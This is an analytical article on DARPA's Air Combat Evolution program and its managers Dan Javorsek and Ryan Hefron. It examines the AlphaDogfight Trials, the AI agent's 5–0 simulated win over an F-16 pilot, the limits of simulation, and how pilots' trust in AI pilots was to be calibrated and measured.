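# Dan Javorsek and Ryan Hefron, managers of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program: what they said about AI pilots, trust and the human role

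## Who ran DARPA's air combat AI program, and why did it start with dogfighting?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, started Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to develop AI for air combat and to study whether pilots trust it. The program's test problem was dogfighting, which is close-range combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The military calls the skill basic fighter maneuvers. ACE's AI agents, the software that chooses an aircraft's maneuvers, started in simulators and by 2023 were flying the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, over California.

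Air Force Col. Dan Javorsek (call sign "Animal") managed ACE from its announcement. He also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest among eight teams' AI agents. The winning agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020. Air Force Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron (call sign "Hal") took over ACE in 2021 and led the move from simulation to a real fighter.

Javorsek and Hefron were both program managers. DARPA brings people into that job for a few years to propose research, direct the contractors who do it and represent it in public. According to the agency's biographies, another manager, *Adam Bryant*, "conceived, initiated, and led" radar programs between 2019 and 2023, and a more recent arrival, *Alex Hillman*, is there to "transition" programs, which means getting the armed services to take up the results. Managers therefore have to persuade companies to bid and, later, the services to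 buy, and Javorsek and Hefron were partly talking to those audiences.

### The two managers

Javorsek came to DARPA as a fighter pilot with a doctorate in physics. *Dan Javorsek*, a profile from the speakers' agency Let's Engage, gives the fullest account of his career. It lists postings as an F-16 instructor and mission commander, then as an experimental test pilot in the F-16 and F-22. He left DARPA in 2021 and later commanded the Air Force detachment that runs operational testing of fighters, which checks whether aircraft work under realistic conditions. The detachment's responsibilities included the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed ones.

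After 24 years in uniform, he joined EpiSci, a small AI company, as chief technology officer and later became its president. He already knew the firm, which had competed in the trials. In November 2020, while Javorsek was managing ACE, DARPA (2020) announced that EpiSci was one of five organizations with contracts to write the program's dogfighting algorithms. Applied Intuition, a vehicle-software company, has since bought EpiSci, and its *2025 In Review* lists AI-piloted fighter jets and drone swarms among the uses of EpiSci's software. Javorsek is now chief strategy officer at another autonomy company, according to Scientific Systems' *Dan “Animal” Javorsek*. He also sits on a Pentagon advisory panel, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, according to its biography *Dan Javorsek* (2025). His best-known statements about AI pilots date from 2019 to 2021, when he was a serving officer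 with a program to defend but no product to sell. His statements since joining EpiSci are those of someone who works in the industry.

Hefron's background is closer to the software. According to his DARPA biography, *Ryan Hefron*, he has a doctorate in computer science from the Air Force Institute of Technology and served operationally in B-52 bombers. He then taught at the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flies the X-62A, and was deputy manager of an Air Force Research Laboratory program on autonomous air combat before joining DARPA in July 2021. The biography is undated and still lists him as a program manager, which may be out of date because DARPA's managers usually move on after a few years.

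There is good evidence that Javorsek started and ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, but little evidence that he designed them. In the notes to *Flying the F-22* (2021), a podcast episode on which he was the guest, omega tau's producers call him the trials' "initiator", which is the closest to a direct attribution. His Pentagon biography credits him with leading the trials, and Lockheed Martin's team made him a co-author of the paper on its entry, Pope, Ide and colleagues' *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021). DeMay, White and colleagues, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the contest, name no single originator in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). They write that the laboratory had "a critical role in shaping and developing" the contest and worked out its structure. They also cite ACE's web page, as of May 2021, under the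 name K. Plaks, so a third person may have managed the program between Javorsek and Hefron.

### What ACE set out to do

DARPA's notice inviting entries, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019), named Javorsek as technical contact and described the trials as both independent of ACE and sponsored by it. The trials were meant to attract AI developers who had never worked for the Pentagon. According to DeMay and colleagues, they were also meant to reduce the risk of the larger program by testing whether an AI could learn to dogfight at all.

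The ACE program itself had four parts. Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI wrote the algorithms, which had to progress from one-on-one fights to two-on-one and two-on-two. SoarTech worked on cockpit displays and ways to measure pilots' trust. Dynetics and Lockheed Martin studied whether the algorithms would scale to much larger battles. Calspan was to supply L-39 jets, each with a safety pilot aboard who could switch off the AI and take over. The plan was to start in simulation, then move to small drones and finally full-size aircraft, though the X-62A later did the full-size flying.

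ACE's work on trust mattered more than its publicity suggested. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office that housed ACE, said the program was "ultimately focused on developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy". DARPA's program page, *ACE*, commits the program to calibrating trust as well as increasing it. Calibrated trust matches what a system can do, so that a pilot lets it work when it is behaving well and overrides it when it isn't.

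### The argument for dogfights

In May 2019, DARPA made its case for starting with dogfighting in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight*, an unsigned announcement that quotes Javorsek at length. The agency conceded that dogfights "should be rare in the future", but based its argument on how air forces train people. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight after they learn to take off, navigate and land, though few will ever dogfight in war. Instructors teach it anyway because it is "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* makes the same point from a pilot's perspective. Practice makes control of the aircraft instinctive, which leaves the mind free for the harder problems of a modern battlefield.

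DARPA described a dogfight as highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in what one pilot does can produce a large change in what follows. But it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. These features suit reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error against a score. DeMay and colleagues explain that fixed rules translate easily into rewards, and that a simulator can run fights much faster than real time, which gives an agent an enormous amount of practice.

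DARPA therefore concluded that an AI should prove itself at the basics before anyone gives it more to do. Javorsek said the scenarios would get harder only once pilots were confident that the algorithms could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". Instructor pilots would ride in the autonomous aircraft and watch, much as they do with students. The trials would also get harder in stages. Under DARPA's notice, the agents would first face an opponent with restricted power, turning force and maneuvers, then one with restricted power only, and finally one with no restrictions. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, his slides for a March 2021 conference, Javorsek (2021) summarized the approach: "Use existing methods designed for humans to mature autonomy and build trust."

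Much of the case for starting with dogfighting was about persuading fighter pilots. They could judge a dogfight for themselves, but very few could interpret a score on a machine-learning benchmark. "Warfighters trust things that work," Javorsek said when DARPA (2019) named the eight teams. David Honey, the agency's deputy director, said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s AlphaDogfight Tests AI Pilot’s Combat Chops* that AI had to "earn its wings first". DARPA originally planned to hold the final at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a crowd of fighter pilots would watch and criticize as one of their own fought the winning AI, but the pandemic prevented this.

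### The pilot as battle manager

Javorsek wanted the AI to do the flying so that the pilot could manage the battle. In August 2020 he told *Popular Science* (*Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*) that software would take the "low-level, maneuvering, tactical tasks" and people would become "battle managers", able to read the "context, intent, and sentiment of the adversary". According to DARPA's program page, a human may set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the autonomous system handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. Sue Halpern (2022) reported in *The New Yorker* that the agency compares the human to a football coach who picks the players and positions them to run plays.

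The idea was older than ACE. Javorsek's 2021 slides quote a 2018 Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, which called for each operator to control several vehicles and so become a "mission manager". ACE tied this idea to mosaic warfare, DARPA's term for fighting with a mix of some crewed aircraft and many cheap uncrewed ones instead of a few very capable crewed aircraft, which are expensive and take many years to develop. Commanders could recombine the pieces for different jobs and replace the ones they lost. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Halpern that if the enemy shoots one down, "it's not as big of a deal".

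One person cannot fly several aircraft by hand, so mosaic warfare needs aircraft that maneuver without help. It also needs a pilot who is willing to stop watching them, because a pilot who keeps looking up to check on the AI is not managing the battle. These two needs link mosaic warfare to dogfighting.

The division of labor is hard to maintain in a gunfight. In the trials, an agent won by bringing its aircraft into the right position behind or in front of the other one, so the maneuver and the shot were nearly the same act. Pettyjohn had a broader doubt, saying she had "a hard time imagining" how people could stay in the loop when everything depends on deciding faster than the enemy. Javorsek seems to have considered the matter open. His slides list the human's place on the loop as "debatable" (a person on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can intervene). He listed the claim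 that pilots without AI would lose to an enemy who had it as not debatable.

He was blunter in the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, where he compared the moment to the arrival of tanks in the First World War and asked how today's fighter pilots were not "the horse-mounted cavalry of the 21st century". Many cavalry regiments survived in armored vehicles, and he was offering pilots a roughly similar future.

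### Is a dogfight the right test?

One objection to starting with dogfighting is that fighters no longer fight this way. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020) dates the last recorded gun duel to 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, when an Iranian F-4 shot down an Iraqi Su-22. It likens dogfighting practice to parade-ground drill and military bands. In CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, defense analyst Christopher Bassler called one-on-one gun combat "increasingly a relic" because sensors and missiles now reach so much farther. A Navy squadron commander disagreed in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, calling the death of the dogfight "a tired" argument, though he declined to go through it again.

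Javorsek replied that an AI had to manage the more basic task of dogfighting first, even though a military might well want to send an uncrewed fighter ahead to scout or to attack air defenses. He told Popular Science that projects outside DARPA had "tended to fixate" on combat beyond visual range, "which is not the first thing we do with our pilots". This answers the charge that dogfighting was irrelevant, since DARPA had never said that dogfights were coming back. Bassler himself thought the agency had "appropriately" picked a simplified problem.

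The training analogy assumes that software should learn in the order people do. Human pilots start with close combat because handling the aircraft has to become automatic before they can attend to radar and wingmen. An AI agent doesn't need to free up attention in this way, and mastering close combat doesn't make it any better at interpreting a radar picture. The analogy is a strong account of what would convince pilots, but a much weaker one of what a machine needs to learn first.

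Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told FedScoop for *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight* that DARPA had probably chosen dogfighting simply because it is cool and relatively easy to program. She had a point, since dogfighting has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, which do much to make a task easy to program. Even so, at the first trial, in November 2019, agents flew into the ground or, in Javorsek's words, "would just forget about the bad guy altogether". By the second, in January 2020, about four months after they started, the leading teams had something that looked like dogfighting.

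ACE's designers did not assume that success at dogfighting would carry over to other tasks. They devoted one of the program's four strands to scaling, and Javorsek said in November 2020 that DARPA would evaluate how well each team moved from close-range combat to "the broader, more complex battlespace". The trials had left out much of what makes that move difficult. For example, the agents had perfect information about the state of the fight, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic.

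In November 2022 DARPA opened a successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), to bids, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). AIR deals with fights beyond visual range among several aircraft. DARPA's program page, *AIR*, lists the "previously avoided" problems that the program now has to face, including real sensors, larger engagements, uncertain knowledge of the enemy and deception. Winning a simulated dogfight does not show that an agent can handle these problems. AIR builds on ACE's methods, so some of the engineering has carried over. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, went much further in an article from Edwards Air Force Base, saying that every lesson of the X-62A work "applies to every task" one could give an autonomous system. That is plausible for lessons about how to test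 such software and fly it safely, but much less so for dogfighting skill.

Pilots' trust in an AI may transfer to new tasks more easily than the AI's skill does, which would be a problem. A pilot who has watched an AI win dogfights and then hands it a long-range fight against an enemy using decoys is relying on its record at a different task. Javorsek's rule that harder scenarios must wait for confidence in the simpler ones protects against this only if the AI has to earn that confidence again at each new task.

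## What did Javorsek conclude from the AI's 5–0 win over a human pilot?

In the days around the match, Javorsek concluded that the trials had met their goal of showing fighter pilots that an AI could learn to dogfight. He also warned that a win in simulation might not carry over to a real aircraft. Seven months later, in slides for a defense conference, he wrote that it was "not debatable" that pilots without AI would lose to an enemy who had it. The trials support his first conclusion much better than this later claim.

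### How the fights worked

Eight teams entered, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. They met at the Applied Physics Laboratory for two events and online for the final on August 18–20, 2020. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) dates the first event to November 2019, which matches the laboratory's timeline, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives October. The second event took place in January 2020. At both, the teams fought agents that the laboratory had written. In the final, they fought five of the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the top four went into a knockout on the third. Heron Systems, which had about 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the deciding match and then faced the human pilot.

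Both aircraft were simulated F-16s armed only with guns. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), another paper Javorsek co-authored, sets out the rules. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone projecting from its nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet. A shot from 500 feet did five times as much damage per second as one from 2,500 feet, and a shot from ahead counted as much as one from behind. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within five minutes, the fight was a draw. The agents received exact data on both aircraft, with no sensor noise.

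According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks in billions of dogfights against 102 other agents. Falco won by turning hard toward its opponent at the start and shooting from in front.

The human pilot, "Banger", flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the jet and had graduated from the Air Force Weapons School's instructor course. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The laboratory had designed the headset's display to give him the same information as the agent. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported that Justin Mock, one of the commentators, expected "a really close fight".

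Each of the five fights began with neither side at an advantage, and Falco won the first four with quick kills as the two aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by turning hard out of the agent's plane of motion, then dragged the fight down toward the minimum altitude. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had once broken the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had since trained them to stop doing so, and Banger lost again. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

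### What Javorsek claimed, and what he held back

Javorsek called the trials "a phenomenal success, accomplishing exactly what we'd set out to do". He said the goal had been "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot", and ultimately of fighter pilots in general, by showing that an AI could quickly learn basic fighter maneuvers and use them in a simulated dogfight.

Two weeks before the final, Javorsek told DARPA's press office that the trials were about increasing trust in AI "regardless of whether the human or machine wins". He made that goal easy to meet. After the match, he said he would count it as a success if it had convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was intelligent, creative and making smart decisions.

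Banger was partly convinced. He told Aviation Week that he would "have a lack of integrity" if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine motor control and its ability to score kills. He also told reporters that technology could out-think and out-react a human "in a precise, pristine environment". He did not, in either comment, credit the AI with the creativity that Javorsek hoped pilots would see.

Javorsek was cautious about what the score meant outside the simulator. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports him saying that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust anything from simulation alone. The Next Web quoted him as saying, "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." Engineers build the simulator, choose what counts as winning and can keep training their software until it wins, so they can learn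 little from a win there until someone repeats it elsewhere. Javorsek had noticed "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights and thought the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", a quirk of the simulation that gave it an advantage no real aircraft would have.

Pope and colleagues give an example of how fragile a simulated result can be. Lockheed Martin's agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently. The discrepancies were around one part in a million, but they compounded 50 times per simulated second until the aircraft drifted well off course. The team fixed the problem by training the agent on truncated numbers. Javorsek had a different kind of artifact in mind, and this one affected a different agent from the one that beat Banger.

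### Why he welcomed the broken training rules

In training, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take a gunshot at more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, which rules out nearly head-on shots. Falco's whole strategy depended on ignoring these limits. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before veering away.

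Javorsek said the agents were "routinely" breaking both limits and gaining from it, "which is in all honesty exactly what we want". He said he wanted this because AI could help explore "the tactics space that we just don't accept from a risk perspective", as quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020).

The limits protect people in practice fights and wouldn't apply in a war, but pilots who obey them for years build habits around them. Banger said he was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something or taking a high-angle shot, and "the AI would exploit that". An enemy's AI might exploit it too. A simulator is the obvious place to find out how much those habits hurt pilots in a fight, because nobody dies there.

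Some of the danger would be just as real in war, though. The Aviationist pointed out that the 500-foot bubble also reflects combat experience, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at close range has to avoid the wreckage. In the rules that Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft could lose only by being hit by gunfire or flying too low. They mention no penalty for a collision or flying through debris, so an agent trained under those rules had an incentive to fly in close and none to avoid those hazards.

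The final between the two best agents suggests how much this mattered. Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off its attack inside about 800 feet to set up a better position for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. When it survived the first exchange, it could generally gain and keep the better position. Its developers had just lost and had a product to defend, but they made a fair point when they argued that this approach made it a more trustworthy co-pilot or wingman for situations in which self-preservation matters most.

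Falco's tactics might suit a cheap uncrewed aircraft. Banger said he "would love to have" an autonomous system take the head-on shot in combat. The tactics suit Javorsek's own plan less well, because a pilot would be in the aircraft during the head-on pass. In DARPA's announcement of the result, Javorsek described an AI that handles the dogfighting while "the onboard pilot" acts as battle manager. When ACE moved to real jets, its agents had to follow safety rules again.

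### What the critics added

C.W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot with a popular video series, thought Banger had used the wrong tactics. According to The Aviationist's summary, Falco shot as soon as it could, while Banger flew a standard F-16 game plan, maneuvering for a shot from behind and never trying a head-on shot, even when he had the chance. Lemoine also said that fighter pilots don't practice dogfighting in simulators, which lack the noise, stress, G-forces and field of view of a real dogfight. By that reasoning, a keen player of flight-simulator games might have given Falco more trouble. The Aviationist also objected to the rules, under which nobody had to pull a trigger and Falco had complete information about its opponent.

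Javorsek had already conceded much of this. His remarks about the training limits largely explain why Banger passed up head-on shots, and his warnings about simulation cover the general lack of realism. It is less clear whether he raised the problem of perfect information at the time. The Next Web and Space War's *Artificial intelligence wins over man in simulated aerial dogfight* both mention it next to his caveats without clearly attributing it to him. The later paper with his name on it acknowledges that the data was noise-free and lists imperfect information as future work. He doesn't appear to have addressed the missing trigger or Banger's lack of practice in simulators.

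These objections don't all carry the same weight. Neither side had a trigger, but this spared the developers a difficult problem. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, told Aviation Week that data for learning when to fire is "really sparse". Without a trigger, any instant of alignment also did damage, whereas a real gun's bullets take time to arrive and soon run out. The simulator's lack of realism helped Banger in one respect, because he could pull nine simulated Gs without feeling the strain that would have worn him down in a real jet.

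Perfect information is the most serious problem because Falco's wins depended on precise aim. At 500 feet, where a hit did the most damage, the two-degree cone extended only about nine feet either side of the line of aim, compared with about 52 feet at 3,000 feet. An agent that had to estimate its opponent's position from real sensors, with errors of even a few feet, would have struggled to hold that aim at close range while the two aircraft rushed toward each other. The Royal Aeronautical Society also noted that no real aircraft can see in every direction with such precision. Banger's display was supposed to give him the same information as the agent, but he had to read it, decide what to do and move his hands.

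Given Lemoine's point about the head-on shots, a pilot who took them might have won a fight or two. But Heron's agent wasn't the only one to beat a human. According to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the weapons instructor course, taking shots from the front and side and punishing the pilot's mistakes. They don't name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. The second result makes it unlikely that the human lost only because of some peculiarity of Falco, but it doesn't rule out a peculiarity of the simulator, which both agents had trained in.

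### Was it "not debatable"?

In a March 2021 conference slide headed "competition proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat", Javorsek noted that the teams had built an AI able to beat a "Top Gun pilot" in months, without the big commercial AI companies and mostly by applying existing techniques. The trials support this. Bell said Heron's agents were "not very good at flying" a week before the first event, and nine months later one of them beat Banger. Lockheed Martin's team developed its own way of switching between tactics, but built its agent largely from published methods.

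On the same slide, Javorsek left open where the human sits on the loop but treated it as settled that pilots without AI assistance "will lose to AI assisted adversary". As written, that claim goes far beyond what the trials tested, although the heading does include the word "aspects" and another slide lists validation, safety and novelty among the remaining challenges. Javorsek may well have qualified the claim aloud.

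No human in the trials flew with AI assistance; the AI and the pilot each fought alone. Javorsek's claim follows from that result only if the agent's advantage would survive imperfect sensors and real weapons, and would still matter in a battle decided mostly by long-range missiles. A human and an AI together would also have to keep that advantage, even though the human might misjudge when to override the AI. ACE existed largely because DARPA didn't know whether they would.

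Five fights is also a small number. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about one time in 20. If Lockheed Martin's five wins are added and the two agents are treated as equals, a pilot with about a 26% chance of winning each fight would lose all ten equally often. So the agents were very probably better than their human opponents under these rules. But those opponents were only one or two people, and more fights in the same simulator wouldn't show how the agents would perform outside it.

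On the slide, Javorsek also quoted an argument by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, who reasoned from AI's victories at Go and StarCraft that it would dominate humans "in any structured contest between offense and defense". A simulated gunfight is a structured contest, but it's much harder to say that about a war. Tim Grayson, whose office housed ACE, had drawn roughly this distinction after the match, when he told Aviation Week that dogfighting was "a closed-world problem" that an AI could learn very well, while machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions involved in managing a battle.

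If software can help with tasks that need speed and precision, a pilot who has it should usually beat an equally good pilot who doesn't. This weaker version of the claim is reasonable, and Javorsek may have meant little more than this. But it rests on general reasoning about useful tools, and Banger's five defeats add only a little support.

### Ten years to a combat fighter

Javorsek compared fighter pilots to horse-mounted cavalry, but his timetable for their decline was slow. On the day of the match, he said that even a perfect, finished system would take about ten years to put into a combat jet such as an F-15 or F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Because he was assuming that the AI already worked, the ten years must have been for everything else, such as fitting it to the aircraft and getting it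 approved. He expected the technology to end up in uncrewed aircraft, but to be used first as a more advanced tactical autopilot. He said a version of Heron's agent that flew the entire airplane was "still quite a ways off".

Javorsek's conclusion was more cautious than his superiors' public statements. In a speech opening the competition, DARPA's David Honey said the tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers", as the Center for Public Integrity reported.

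The Aviationist reported instead that Javorsek expected such systems to need ten years before they could fly a real F-16. If he said that, he was badly wrong, since ACE's agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, by 2023. But the magazine's version concerns combat aircraft, so flights in a research jet with safety pilots aboard don't disprove it. On that reading, the ten-year estimate runs until August 2030.

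## How did the two managers think pilots would come to trust the AI?

Javorsek thought pilots would learn to trust an AI by working with it for many hours while they could still take over, much as riders get to know a horse. Hefron worried that a system's early mistakes could put pilots off for a long time. ACE also paid researchers to measure trust in the cockpit. By 2024, however, the head of the Test Pilot School was using "trust" to refer instead to whether the AI did its job while following the rules of safe flying.

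### The horse comparison

Javorsek thought working with an AI in a fighter would be more like riding a horse than operating a machine. In a February 2021 podcast, Nextgov's *Machine Beat Man in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Now What?*, he said that beginners often think a horse is "just a biological motorcycle", but that he preferred to start with "a partnership that you have with your horse", because the animal has a mind of its own.

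A motorcycle goes where its rider steers it, but a horse may notice something its rider has missed, and it may also shy or refuse a jump. Riders learn to choose the direction and leave the footwork to the horse, but also to recognize when it is about to do something they don't want. For pilots, the equivalent would be to watch an agent fly many fights, learn its habits and rehearse taking over. In his 2021 slides, Javorsek called a similar idea the "custody of trust", which he wanted to maintain through increasingly realistic experiments.

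The comparison with a horse is limited because a horse doesn't want to crash any more than its rider does, whereas an agent avoids collisions only if its designers make it. A horse also stays the same animal, but Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* that his team could switch between versions of an agent in the air, between fights. What a pilot has learned about an agent could therefore be out of date before landing. But what one pilot learns about a version should help everyone else who flies with it, which is much less true of horses.

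The roboticist Eakta Jain learned to ride horses to study how their behavior could inspire robots that people trust, according to Science News' *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots*. In her approach, designers adapt the machine to people, whereas in Javorsek's comparison with horses it is mostly the pilot who adapts.

### Why Javorsek envied the carmakers

Javorsek made his fullest argument about trust in a September 2022 talk to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. By then he had left DARPA and was running the US operational test team for the F-35 fighter. In his slides, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), he asked why autonomy had started in the air but fallen behind there. He dated the first aircraft autopilot to 1912 and cruise control in cars to 1945. Yet he judged that cars were approaching level 5 of the standard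 automation scale, at which a vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. Air combat, in his view, was struggling to reach level 3, at which the machine operates itself in some conditions but may request help.

He explained that carmakers had added features such as adaptive cruise control and lane assist one at a time, while a human supervised. Drivers had only one modest feature to judge at a time, and their supervision let the companies collect enormous mileage. By his count, the car industry had spent 20 years and used thousands of vehicles to get from level 2 to level 5. For the same step in air combat, he counted zero years and one aircraft for the Air Force, the X-62A, to which ACE would add two L-39s. He concluded that the US military was "effectively skipping human-on-the-loop but this is changing".

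This makes more sense as a complaint about scale than as a literal criticism, which would be unfair because ACE planned from the start to have safety pilots aboard its full-size jets. A few test pilots in one or two jets can't give a whole air force the experience that millions of drivers got from cruise control. It is also partly a criticism of the program Javorsek had run, because ACE's stages made the aircraft more realistic and the fights larger, but its agents did all the maneuvering from the beginning.

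The car industry's history was also more complicated than his slides suggest. Tesla sold assistance features to drivers, but Waymo, which he cited for its mileage, aimed at full self-driving and used trained operators to supervise its test cars. Those miles gave Waymo's engineers confidence, but they didn't get ordinary drivers used to sharing control.

### His remedies

Javorsek's main proposal was to turn all crewed aircraft into test aircraft for autonomy. Whole squadrons would fly thousands of hours with features that assist the pilot before anyone moved to full autonomy. One of his examples was Death Claw, which automates the last part of aiming the gun. Pilots tried it in November 2017 on the jet that later became the X-62A, and he reported that all their comments were positive.

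Javorsek also favored hybrid AI designs, which he presented as a lesson of the AlphaDogfight Trials. An agent that follows hand-written rules is easy to explain but never does anything new. One that learns everything by trial and error may find tactics nobody has thought of, but engineers can explain very little of what it does. A hybrid combines learned behavior with rules and a hierarchy, so a pilot might at least be able to see which tactic the agent has chosen. Javorsek called this the "best of both worlds", but in his own comparison he credited hybrids with only "some explainability" and "potential for novelty", which sounds more like a compromise.

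He proposed setting bounds on behavior that nobody can predict. In his flowchart, testers first check whether they can predict everything a system will do from the laws of physics, with at most small and well-behaved errors. If they can't, they check whether they can bound its outputs "with physical certainty". If they can't do that either, they must redesign the system or the test. If they can, they can fly it and calculate the risk from the bounds, even if they don't know what it will do inside them. For example, an agent might be free to choose any maneuver while a separate device keeps the aircraft above a certain altitude.

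This is a sensible way to test an opaque system, and it doesn't depend on anyone trusting the AI. But setting a minimum altitude for an aircraft is much easier than setting limits on tactical judgment, and an agent could stay within every physical limit and still chase a decoy.

### Checking the 275 million miles

To show how far behind the Air Force was, Javorsek wrote that it takes 275 million miles to prove a self-driving vehicle "at least as trustworthy as a human". His source was *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock took the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that their death rate was no higher.

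If the chance of a fatal failure in any mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance must fall to 5%, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles, so Javorsek quoted the number correctly.

He didn't mention that the figure covers only deaths and assumes that none occur. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

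Suppose that human fighter pilots have two serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. By the same method, showing that an AI is no worse would take 3/0.00002, or 150,000, flight hours without a serious mishap. A squadron of 24 jets, each flying 250 hours a year, would need 25 years to fly that much. Javorsek asked for thousands of hours, but 5,000 hours without a serious mishap would show only that the AI has fewer than 60 per 100,000 hours, a limit 30 times the assumed human rate.

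So Javorsek's remedy falls far short of the standard he cited. Kalra and Paddock thought that even carmakers couldn't "simply drive their way to safety" and would have to demonstrate it in other ways. Javorsek partly agreed, since his slides say that miles alone are not enough, and his bounds are one other way to demonstrate safety.

Extra flying would help much more with hours per disengagement, the measure he wanted to use. A disengagement happens when the person supervising an autonomous vehicle takes back control. Disengagements should be far more common than crashes, so testers can record enough of them sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers need about 96 events of any kind to estimate their rate to within 20%. If pilots took over once every ten hours, that would mean 960 hours, or about two months' flying for the same squadron.

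But a disengagement depends on the pilot as well as the AI. A pilot may take over out of nervousness when the AI is flying well, or be too complacent to step in when it makes a dangerous mistake. If the hours between disengagements go up, either the AI has improved or the pilots have stopped watching it carefully. The measure alone can't separate calibrated trust from blind faith, the distinction in the title of his talk. Someone would also have to review each flight for unnecessary takeovers and for necessary ones that didn't happen.

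### Hefron and the ground-collision system

Hefron told Sue Halpern, for her January 2022 *New Yorker* article, that persuading pilots to hand over control was "probably the paramount challenge". His example was Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes over an F-16 when it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground. The system sometimes pulled the jet up when there was no danger, which left test pilots wary of it for years.

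Seck's *Teaming Up With AI* (2023) reports that the Air Force began adding Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in 2014 and that false alarms led some pilots to disable it. Engineers improved the system and commanders ordered pilots to use it. By late 2023 it had saved 11 pilots who had passed out or become disoriented.

Javorsek's slides list Auto-GCAS among the assistance features that squadrons could start with. Hefron's account suggests that starting small isn't enough to win pilots' trust. Auto-GCAS had one narrow job and a pilot in the cockpit, yet pilots were still wary of it at first. Their wariness was reasonable, since the system took the controls for no reason. But wariness can outlast the fault that caused it, because a pilot who has switched a system off won't see that it has improved.

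Seck reports that one pilot in an early ACE experiment also kept turning off the AI before it could help him, convinced that it would make a mistake. Commanders could order pilots to leave a dogfighting agent on, as they did with Auto-GCAS, but pilots might take longer to trust it. A pilot whose agent wins a dogfight can't be sure that he wouldn't have won it himself, whereas one who wakes up in a climbing jet knows that Auto-GCAS has just saved him.

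### Measuring trust in Iowa

ACE's researchers tried to measure trust in flight at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which Tom Schnell directs. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets while an agent fought a real opponent. The pilot being studied played a battle-management game in the cockpit and could stop the fight if he disliked what the agent was doing. Instruments tracked his eyes and head and recorded responses such as heart rate and sweating. The researchers expected a pilot to concentrate on the game if he trusted the agent and to keep looking up if he didn't.

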